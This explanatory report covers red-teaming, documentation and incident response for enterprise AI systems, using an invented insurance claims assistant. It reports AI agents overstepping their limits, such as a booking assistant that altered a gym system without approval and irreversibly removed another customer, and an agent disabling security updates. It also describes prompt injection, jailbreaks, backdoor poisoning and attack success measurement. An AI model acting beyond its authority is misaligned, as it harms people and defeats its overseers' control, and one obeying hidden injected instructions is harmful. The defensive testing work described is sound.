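# Red-teaming, documentation and response teams as safeguards for enterprise AI systems

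## What are the three safeguards, and what do they protect?

An enterprise AI system is an AI model together with the instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and people around it in an organisation. Companies and public bodies use such systems to answer customers, search records and write software. Some of the systems are agents, which can also take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The firms that train the models provide a first layer of protection by training them to refuse certain requests. Organisations that use the models rely on three further safeguards. In a red-team exercise, people attack the system, with permission, to find out how it can fail. Documentation records what the system is. A response team has the duty and authority to investigate, contain and repair AI security incidents.

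Providers and deployers share this work. A provider develops a model or AI product and supplies it to others, while a deployer uses it in its own business. Neither can inspect or repair the whole system alone, because the provider knows how it trained the model and can retrain it, while the deployer decides which documents the model reads and what it may do with them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, divides the roles further into developers, vendors and operators, but the practical difficulty is the same.

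### The parts of the system

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI assistant to handle claims. Customers email documents such as repair invoices and medical notes. The assistant reads them, searches the insurer's policy records, drafts a reply for staff to send, and can approve payments of up to 500 euros without staff approval. The insurer is the deployer. It rents the model from a provider and accesses it over the internet.

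| Part | In the invented claims assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's language model | It produces a plausible falsehood, or a new version behaves differently from the old one |
| Standing instructions | The insurer's text on tone, cover rules and when to call a human | The wording is ambiguous, or other text in the prompt overrides it |
| Retrieved documents | Emailed invoices and notes, policy records | A document contains false facts or hidden instructions |
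| Tools | Record search, email drafting, the payment function | A third-party component is faulty or malicious, or returns text that the model treats as an order |
| Permissions | Read access to policies, authority over small payments | They are wider than the task needs, or the system checks them once at start-up and never again |
| Logs | A record of each prompt, search and payment | They are incomplete, scattered, or too bulky for anyone to read |

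Published lists of the parts vary a little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add memory (what an agent keeps from earlier work) and the workflow it uses to plan. *What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists four components: model, tools, instructions and memory.

The worst failures involve several parts of a system at once. As an example, the six agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that, to save time, gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action took place under the agent's trusted identity. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few rights gets a more privileged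 one to act on its behalf. The claims assistant has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because anyone can email it and it can spend money.

### Attacks, and failures that need no attacker

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, a user types it. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in material that the model will read later, which requires no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. For the claims assistant, the equivalent is an invoice with an invisible line saying that the claim has already passed review.

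A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its rules forbid. It defeats the limits that the provider trained into the model, whereas an injection replaces the deployer's wishes with the attacker's. A single message can do both. Cisco, which sells security products, tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with attacks spread over long conversations. Success rates reached as high as 92%, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. This maximum is a poor guide to how the typical model performs, but it suggests that a model's refusal of one bad request is weak evidence that it will refuse the twentieth.

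Data poisoning happens earlier, in the material a model learns from. Help Net Security also reports on research in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. General performance did not change, so a deployer who runs only ordinary quality tests would have no reason to suspect anything. Downloaded model files pose a related danger because some contain code that runs as soon as the model loads.

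Leakage is the escape of information that the system holds. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports what Microsoft's internal red team learned from testing the company's own products. It warns that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, so any private information in the input should be assumed to be at risk of appearing in the output. An assistant that holds one customer's medical notes while it reads another person's email has both private information and untrusted input.

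Many failures involve no attacker. A model may fill a gap in its knowledge with an invented policy clause. An agent may also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies give the example of an agent that must maximise a server's running time and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case that came to light in Australia in August 2026. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore have their testers play ordinary users as well as criminals. They think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent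 user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it.

A survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) gives a rough idea of how often agents overstep. EMA questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed explains that this total combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught in time. (*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) seems to count the near misses in addition to the 65%.) EMA did the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Even if the 202 were a random sample of such organisations, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points,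 and the published results do not separate minor impacts from serious ones.

Two other vendor-backed surveys found lower shares. Salt Security found that 49.8% of more than 380 professionals had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action in the past 12 months, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) puts the share at 53%, based on 445 responses from September and November 2025; the vendor Zenity financed that survey and helped to write the questions. In the same press release, Zenity's chief executive describes violations as routine at nine organisations in ten, apparently based on the 8% who said that their agents never exceed their permissions. The three surveys' questions differ too much for the results to show a trend. The results support only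 the claim that about half to two thirds of respondents know of or suspect at least one such event, and they do not give a rate per agent or per task.

### Why ordinary software security covers only part of this

Much of the work of protecting AI systems is ordinary software security. In one Microsoft operation, an outdated media-processing component in an AI video service let a crafted file reach internal resources. The AI model played no part, and the product team fixed the problem by updating and isolating the component. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2025) argue for joint teams because attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether or not it involves AI. However, three properties of AI models disrupt the usual routine,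 in which a tester finds a fault, an engineer patches it and the tester confirms the repair.

Identical prompts can lead an AI system to different outputs or actions, because models choose their words partly at random and an agent's surroundings change from one run to the next. Flaws in conventional software can usually be reproduced, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers who find a harmful response from a model still do not know how likely it is to recur or which similar prompts would also produce it. A single clean test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. If the claims assistant wrongly approves a certain kind of invoice once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries 50 times has only about a 40% chance of seeing the error.

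A deeper difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Security staff compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Engineers prevent that attack by building queries so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as data. David C argues that a language model can't be fixed this way, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data, or train the model to prioritize the deployer's instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but no boundary inside the model enforces them.

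Many faults therefore have no patch. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make an image classifier get them wrong, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. They add that the security industry has coped with unpatchable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors, by blocking known exploits and layering other defences on top. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to end up like the buffer overflow, a memory fault that was notorious in the early 2000s and that layered defences have since largely contained. David C thinks the parallel fails because the remedies for buffer overflows also depend on separating instructions from data, and doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Both still want deployers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit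 the damage.

David C passes on a simple design rule for doing so: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is awkward to apply to the claims assistant. A stranger who emails an invoice has no right to approve payments, but the insurer bought the assistant to approve payments based on strangers' invoices. The insurer can add checks outside the model, such as a fixed rule that compares the invoice with the policy, or it can accept some remaining risk. The 500-euro limit caps the loss on each claim, but not the total loss from a thousand claims in one night. Somebody has to find out how likely that is, know exactly what the assistant can do, and be able to stop it.

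### How can it fail, what is it, and who acts?

A red-team exercise is an authorised, goal-directed attempt to make a system fail as an adversary or an unlucky user might. In a penetration test, by contrast, testers look for as many exploitable technical flaws as they can find within an agreed scope, while a benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. For the insurer, a penetration test might cover the customer portal and its servers. A benchmark would score the rented model on several thousand standard prompts, which makes the model easy to compare with a rival but does not test the insurer's own payment function. A red team would start from a goal, such as obtaining an unjustified payment, and try any combination of emails, documents and tools that might achieve it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined,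 whereas red-teaming can uncover new ones but takes much more human effort.

A supplier who offers "red-teaming" may mean AI red-teaming or cyber red-teaming, which are rather different services in practice. Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers also left out the planning and scanning stages that cyber teams treat as routine. The term comes from military war games, in which a red side played the enemy, and computer security adopted it for teams that imitate real attackers. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red-teaming work.

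Documentation takes several forms. A model card describes one model's purpose, data, test results and limits in a structured format. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document that developers would publish with each trained model, giving its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. A system card is a provider's longer report on a model or product and its safeguards, usually published at release. Neither can record that the insurer's assistant has authority over payments, because the provider does not know it. That belongs in a deployment record, which the deployer keeps for one system in use and which covers its configuration, data, permissions, owner and tests. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software components in machine-readable form. In the EMA survey, 47% of respondents had no automated, central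 inventory of their agents, so many organisations would struggle even to count the deployment records they need.

A response team matters more where a patch may not exist. If the claims assistant starts approving false invoices on a Saturday night, someone must have the authority to withdraw its payment permission at once and know how to do so without cutting off customers waiting for an answer. TechInformed reports that 32% of EMA's respondents said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while another 55% could detect one within hours but needed manual steps to contain it. In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet, and their administrators had no agreed place to exchange warnings and repairs. The United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency then funded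 the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute has since added a team for AI.

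## How is a red-team exercise against a deployed AI system carried out?

A red-team exercise starts with a harm the organisation fears and ends when someone has checked the fix. Published methods divide the work into different numbers of steps. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex* (2025) has three: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting with an improvement plan. A draft manual that OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, released for public comment in July 2026 has eight. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, five of those eight cover studying the target, attacking it and measuring the damage. Both methods follow much the same order, but a finer division shows what each step needs and produces.

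| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the harms | What the system can do and where people use it | One or a few outcomes to test for |
| 2. Agree scope and rules | Feared outcomes, legal limits, supplier contracts | A signed list of what testers may touch and when they must stop |
| 3. Set the level of access | Scope, budget, secrecy concerns | Accounts, documents, a test copy |
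| 4. Write the threat model | Knowledge of likely attackers and users | Named actors with goals, skills and resources |
| 5. Reconnaissance | Access and threat model | A map of entry points, tools and defences |
| 6. Attack | The map and a list of ideas | Successful and failed attempts |
| 7. Collect evidence | The attempts | Complete records that a colleague can replay |
| 8. Rate severity | Records, estimates of loss | A ranked list of findings |
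| 9. Report | The ranked list | Written findings, each with an owner |
| 10. Repair | Written findings | A changed system, or a signed decision to accept the risk |
| 11. Retest | Old attacks, variants, normal work | Closed or reopened findings, new automated tests |

The insurer's claims assistant, with its authority to pay up to 500 euros unaided, can go through all eleven in an invented exercise.

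### Deciding what to test

Microsoft's internal red team had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, and the first lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from them is to start with the harm a system could cause. A team can then work backwards from an unwanted outcome to find each way it could happen. A team that starts from a favourite attack may prove that it works without learning anything useful to the business. Microsoft's testers choose outcomes by asking what the system can do and where people use it. The first question rules out some tests, because a small model that cannot read text in an unusual encoding cannot follow instructions written in it. The second has more bearing on the size of the harm, since the same model is far more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

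At the insurer, managers from claims, security and legal list three harmful outcomes: a payment the policy doesn't cover, the disclosure of one customer's medical notes to another, and the refusal of a valid claim. They pick the wrongful payment because the assistant can make one on its own. Working backwards, they find four ways it could happen. An invoice could contain hidden instructions. An honest customer could send an invoice that the model misreads. A fault in ordinary software could let someone trigger the payment function directly. A fraudster could also forge a convincing invoice, but the team leaves this out of its test of the assistant because the forgery would fool a clerk too. Sinha and colleagues note that critics fault jailbreak research for skipping this kind of comparison, as when researchers report that a model produced forbidden text but don't check whether a web search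 would have found the same material.

The testers and the host (the organisation whose system they will attack) then write rules of engagement, which fix the scope, the threat model, the permitted methods and the legal terms. Sinha and colleagues borrow this practice from cyber security and describe it as a set of duties on both sides. The host states its goals, the attackers it worries about and the form it needs the results in, and gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The red team contributes its experience, stays within the agreed limits and discloses faults by the agreed procedure. For high-risk agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the imagined attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools are available, how far testers may deceive staff, and what counts as success.

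Under the insurer's rules, the testers work on a copy of the assistant with the same model version, instructions and tools. Its policyholders are fictional, and payments go to an account the insurer controls. Nobody may attack the provider's servers or trick claims staff. If real customer data appears, the testers stop and phone a named manager. Because the model is rented, the insurer also asks the provider for written consent. Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading providers often don't protect good-faith security research.

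The level of access affects what a result means. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares four levels, from an early model with no safeguards to the finished product in public use. Early access reveals the worst a model can do, but the findings may be obsolete by release. The finished product has every safeguard, including monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it. A deployer faces a similar trade-off with a test copy. If the insurer's copy lacks the live fraud checks, attacks will look easier than they are. For the first week, the insurer gives its testers only an email address, which is all a claimant would have. In the second week it adds the standing instructions and logs so that the testers can find out why an attack worked.

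A threat model then identifies who might cause the harm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it covers what the attacker can reach (only the user's messages, the text that tools return, or the agent's memory) and what the attacker wants. The insurer's first actor is a policyholder who wants money and has ordinary computer skills, an email account and a few free evenings, and the second is an honest customer with a messy invoice. Microsoft's scheme allows for both, since its "actor" need not intend harm. In one operation, the actor was an average user of an image generator. The testers entered prompts about people in everyday scenes without stating anyone's gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes.

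### Who should do the testing?

An in-house team knows the system and can start early. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using internal testers to set a campaign's initial direction, and when trade secrets or legal constraints make outsiders impractical. However, an in-house team may share the designers' assumptions. Few deployers can maintain a permanent AI red team like Microsoft's. The insurer would more likely borrow two people from its security department and an experienced claims handler who knows what a suspicious invoice looks like.

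Hired specialists have experience from many clients and no stake in the design. However, they have to learn the business from scratch, and they profit when a client decides it needs more testing. Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of their work. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project publishes criteria for assessing firms that sell these exercises or automated tools for them. A deployer should at least ask whether the exercise covers the tools and databases around the model.

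In a third kind of exercise, outside experts test a model for the company that makes it. OpenAI has done this for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company first identifies open questions about the model and recruits people suited to answering them. It prioritised natural sciences, cyber security and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading or biased pictures for DALL-E 3. Staff then choose the model version, supply instructions and an interface, and turn the results into repeatable tests. The instructions are loose for exploratory work, while a structured campaign may prescribe the subjects and the format of each finding.

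Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, a fault that would have been hard to plan for. OpenAI then built safeguards against it and a way to measure it. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used the larger set to check whether the system refused or rewrote requests that broke its policies. Building safeguards and further tests from the findings makes an expensive exercise partly reusable and indirectly benefits deployers who had no part in it.

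Ahmad and colleagues, writing as OpenAI staff, say that external testing strengthens trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. The independence is partial, though, because OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that campaigns take a lot of time and money, that testers can suffer from prolonged exposure to disturbing material, and that experts with early access may gain an advantage in their own research or business. The main limitation for the insurer is that its payment function did not exist when OpenAI's testers did their work, so they could not have tried it.

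### Testing the model or testing the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, distinguish micro-level exercises, which probe a model, from macro-level ones, which examine the whole system over its life. They think current practice focuses too much on micro-level exercises. Their macro-level exercise has seven stages, from inception, when a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI, to retirement, when old logs and backups may still hold private data. At the insurer, someone should have asked at the outset why the assistant needed authority to pay. However, defining red-teaming this broadly makes it difficult to distinguish from good project review.

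Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe an exercise by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, against a banking chatbot that had not yet gone live. The testers found an exposed interface and used an old-fashioned SQL injection to gain remote control of the database server. They also found that the application accepted a record of the conversation from the user's side without checking whether it had been altered. When they falsified that record, the model treated it as genuine, disregarded its main instructions and let them make unauthorised account changes. A narrower test that only sent prompts to the model would not have revealed the missing check. Mandiant sells such tests and chose to publish this case, so it is good evidence that these faults occur but does not show how common they are.

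Microsoft's testers have since reached a similar view of agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of exercises against deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025:

- a third-party component, such as a plugin, whose description contains hostile instructions
- text that seems to fit the task but redirects the agent's goal
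- one agent claiming a false identity or false permissions to another
- images or screen elements that mislead an agent operating a graphical interface
- early material in a long session that biases later decisions
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- disclosure of the system's own design, such as its tool names and approval rules

Several of these weaknesses appear only when components interact or over many steps. One agent can deceive another only in a system with several agents, and a biased session may contain no single message that looks wrong. Microsoft concludes that evaluating the model alone will not reveal these weaknesses. It also reports that its testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any others, which suggests that an exercise should include the people who approve actions as well as the software. Microsoft's published summary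 describes this only as "very high frequency" and gives no counts.

Sinha and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at the Software Engineering Institute, go beyond their case for joint teams and argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They identify three habits of cyber teams that AI teams lack. Cyber teams model particular adversaries, including their resources and usual methods, and imitate them closely. They agree rules and disclosure procedures in advance. They also share well-maintained tools, whereas many AI tools are unmaintained research code that does not cover the software around the model. Cyber teams would have to learn to test systems whose behaviour varies between runs, and to consult psychologists or chemists when the feared harm is outside computing.

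Opponents of this view argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws, and separate reward schemes, with their own rules, for people who find them. They fear that the structure of cyber security would not suit a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, that individually safe components can form an unsafe system, and that a secure system can contain an insecure component if the controls around it are good enough. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend cyber security methods, but concede that these may transfer poorly to systems that behave probabilistically.

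Neither side has a controlled comparison of joint and separate teams. The Software Engineering Institute's paper is a position paper funded by the United States Department of Defense, and much of its evidence about current practice comes from published research, which may differ from what companies do privately. The case for joint testing still seems strong for a deployer, because the ordinary software fault and the AI fault in Mandiant's exercise were in the same application, and finding them took one team with both skills.

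### Carrying out the attack

Reconnaissance means finding out how the target works and where outside material can enter it. The insurer's testers send ordinary claims, note which are paid within minutes and which take two days, and infer that staff don't review the small ones. They list every entry point: the email text, attachments, policy notes that a customer can edit in the online portal, and the payment function itself. In many of Microsoft's most damaging attack chains, its testers first had to extract details of the system's design, and they often got them just by asking. An outsider could do the same, so the insurer's testers record what the assistant reveals as a separate finding.

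A red team should usually begin with simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often work as well as the gradient-based methods common in academic research, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods use calculations through a model's internals to find how to change an input to get a chosen output. They need heavy computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not allow. In one operation, a model that accepted both pictures and text usually refused harmful requests that were typed but often complied when the same kind of request came in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an AI detector for fraudulent sites. The pages' makers had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

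This judgement comes from experience, and Microsoft published no head-to-head trial to test it. It is probably right for the insurer's impatient policyholder, but it applies less to a deployer that runs an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same model and use gradient methods on it for as long as they like.

Simple techniques are more powerful when combined. In one operation, Microsoft testers first discovered which internal functions a system had, then used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called them, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. The insurer's exercise is simpler. A plain request in an email to approve an excluded repair fails every time, but an invoice with hidden text succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts. The testers then take the role of the honest customer and send invoices that list one covered repair and one excluded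 repair on the same page. The assistant pays for both in 3 of 40 attempts.

#### What automation does

Making forty attempts by hand is tedious, and a serious exercise may need thousands. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free Python framework, to help automate them. Given an objective and a target, PyRIT can take prompts from a stored collection, convert them into other forms, attack over several turns of conversation, and use another model to score the answers. Repeating attempts also lets the team estimate how often a fault recurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped them move from fully manual probing to manual work with automated support, and find serious faults faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using software to generate attacks at scale first, then having security researchers and specialists in deceiving people look for the multi-step attacks it missed.

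People still decide what would be harmful and whether it has happened. A model can score an answer for hate speech reasonably well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges were less reliable in medicine, cyber security and other specialised subjects, so they brought in experts. When they tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, including bereaved people and users who talk of harming themselves, they worked with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for distinguishing risky answers from acceptable ones. The team also tested one family of Microsoft models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well, but the team does not assume the same for languages with less training data.

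For example, an automated scorer marks one payment as correct because the invoice, the amount and the policy number all match. The insurer's claims handler notices that the repair took place before the policy began.

### From evidence to retest

For each attempt, the testers save the invoice, the model and instruction versions, the policy text the assistant retrieved, every tool call, and the resulting payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this trajectory auditing and also includes memory reads and writes, as well as messages between agents. A polite and accurate letter to the customer may follow a payment that should never have happened, so a tester who saved only the letter would have no evidence of a fault.

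A severity rating combines the damage a fault could allow with the likelihood that someone will cause it. OpenAI asks its testers to rate risk on a fixed scale and note how they arrived at the rating, which lets a reader challenge it. The insurer's team rates the hidden-text fault high. Each loss is small, but no employee sees the payment, the attacker needs no inside knowledge, and nothing limits the number of claims. The team rates the double-repair fault medium because nobody is exploiting it on purpose, though it may already be costing money every week.

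The written finding follows Microsoft's scheme. The system is the complete model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, and techniques are the methods used at each stage. Where possible, the team names both from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The procedure lists the exact steps for reproducing the result. The weakness is what made the attack possible, and the impact is what results from it. The insurer's first finding, with three practical rows added at the end, would read roughly as follows.

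| Field | Finding 1: payment for an excluded repair |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assistant, test copy, with model and instruction versions |
| Actor | Policyholder with an email account and ordinary computer skills |
| Tactics and techniques | Reconnaissance through ordinary claims, then indirect prompt injection in an invoice; procedure in a restricted annex |
| Weakness | The payment function relies on the model's statement that the repair is covered |
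| Impact | Up to 500 euros per claim, with no limit on the total |
| Evidence | 6 payments in 40 attempts, with complete records |
| Severity | High |
| Owner | Claims software team |

The restricted annex matters because a working attack is dangerous information, but others may need that information. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The insurer therefore sends the provider a description of the injection and keeps the details of its own payment function private.

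Sinha and colleagues also recommend reporting an unpatchable fault at two levels, as a general class and as a particular instance. The insurer cannot remove prompt injection as a class, but it can change a payment function that accepts the model's output without checking it. The software team cannot act on a report that lists only "vulnerable to prompt injection".

At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop the repairs. This means that testers don't assess their own repairs and that people who know the code make the changes. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a slightly different arrangement for an organisation about to deploy an agent that handles email or payments, in which the security team both commissions the exercise and decides how to reduce the risks. Under either arrangement, a finding can get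 lost in the handover. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it, repair it and check that the repair has caused no new problem. Without this, they say, red-teaming is "performative". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of testing.

The insurer's software team changes the payment function and leaves the model as it is. Ordinary code now looks up the policy and rejects excluded repairs regardless of the model's output. The team also caps automatic payments at 5,000 euros a day. The red team then resubmits the successful invoice 200 times, along with a dozen variants. The model still follows the hidden text in some runs, but the payment function rejects the payment each time.

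The retest also includes 100 real claims from past years, with the names removed. The new check wrongly rejects four of them because the policy database uses outdated codes for some repairs. The software team corrects the codes, and the testers run everything again before they close the finding. A fix that passes the retest may still fail against new attacks. The successful attacks go into a regression suite, a set of automated tests that every later version must pass before release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* would add a period in shadow mode, in which the assistant processes real claims but cannot pay or send anything. This exposes it to the kinds of invoices customers actually send, and the records can supply more regression tests.

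### When to test again

Red-team results go out of date when the system changes. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, single out structural revisions of an application as a reason to repeat the exercise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists model upgrades, new tools and changed prompts as reasons. A deployer can write down such triggers in advance to avoid arguments about them just before a release.

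| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What the insurer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model may follow hidden text that the old one ignored | The regression suite, then fresh attacks by people |
| Standing instructions | New wording can weaken an earlier limit | The regression suite and a sample of genuine claims |
| Tool, or a tool's description | The model reads the description and may act on it | Reconnaissance and attacks through that tool |
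| Data source | It gives outsiders another place to hide instructions | Injection tests through the new source |
| Permission | An old fault can now do more damage | Severity ratings, then attacks aimed at the new power |

Some of these changes happen without any decision by the deployer. A supplier may update a plugin, including the plain-language description that guides when the model uses it. Microsoft advises organisations to treat such descriptions as code, lock the exact version in use and monitor for changes. Locking the version also makes sense for the model, if the provider offers fixed versions.

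A change in permissions is easy to overlook because the software may stay the same. If the insurer raises the automatic limit from 500 to 2,000 euros, the regression suite will still pass. But the double-repair fault that the team rated medium could now cost four times as much per claim, and the higher limit may attract fraudsters who would not have made the effort for 500 euros.

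## How are red-team results measured, and what do the numbers mean?

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In the insurer's exercise, the hidden-text invoice led to a payment in 6 of 40 attempts, a rate of 15%. Testers use the rate to rank findings and to compare a system before and after a repair, and some providers publish it for their models. The percentage means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as an attempt and as a success, and how capable the attackers were.

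### Attempts, successes and judges

Researchers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests that worked in at least one of several tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the old one had a single final try. If a request works 1% of the time, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two percentages cannot show which method is better.

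Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's word choice set to be unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

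The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a program that looks for a particular action, or another AI model, and all of them make mistakes. If *a* is the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones would report a success rate of 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes would be false.

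For an agent, the best evidence is usually what happened in the systems it can reach. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark with 46 attack scenarios in ten agent applications, checks execution records and the state of the application. The insurer's testers can check whether money arrived in the test account.

### How good are the attackers, and what can they see?

Google DeepMind has measured how much red-team results depend on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents in eight teams search for indirect injections while sharing notes and their best results. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attack had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The percentages below are the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first 150 queries succeeded.

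| Model running the attack | Target's reasoning | Gemini 3.8 Flash as target | Gemini 4 Argon as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Hidden | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hidden | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Visible | 39% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 66% | 13% |

The stronger attacking model more than doubled the rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Letting the attackers read the target's reasoning also helped them, but less.

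Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, tested some of the same targets with a much weaker attack. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testers planted one fixed message in the material the agent read, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash obeyed it in none of 949 episodes. DeepMind's swarm broke the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. The difference comes partly from the attackers' skill and persistence, and partly from what they asked the model to do. Reflection's message asked for things a model might recognise as harmful, such as forwarding a security code, whereas DeepMind deliberately chose harmless actions so that a model's knowledge of security would not protect it. A buyer who saw only one of these results would be badly misled about the model.

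DeepMind also switched off the defences that normally surround its Gemini models. In a smaller test with the defences on, a swarm driven by a different model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 queries allowed for each. The two tests' scenarios and query budgets differ too much to isolate the effect of the defences, but the rates measured without them may not apply to a deployer who buys the complete service.

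### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance is about 59% in ten attempts. At 15%, the rate for the insurer's invoice, it is 56% in five attempts.

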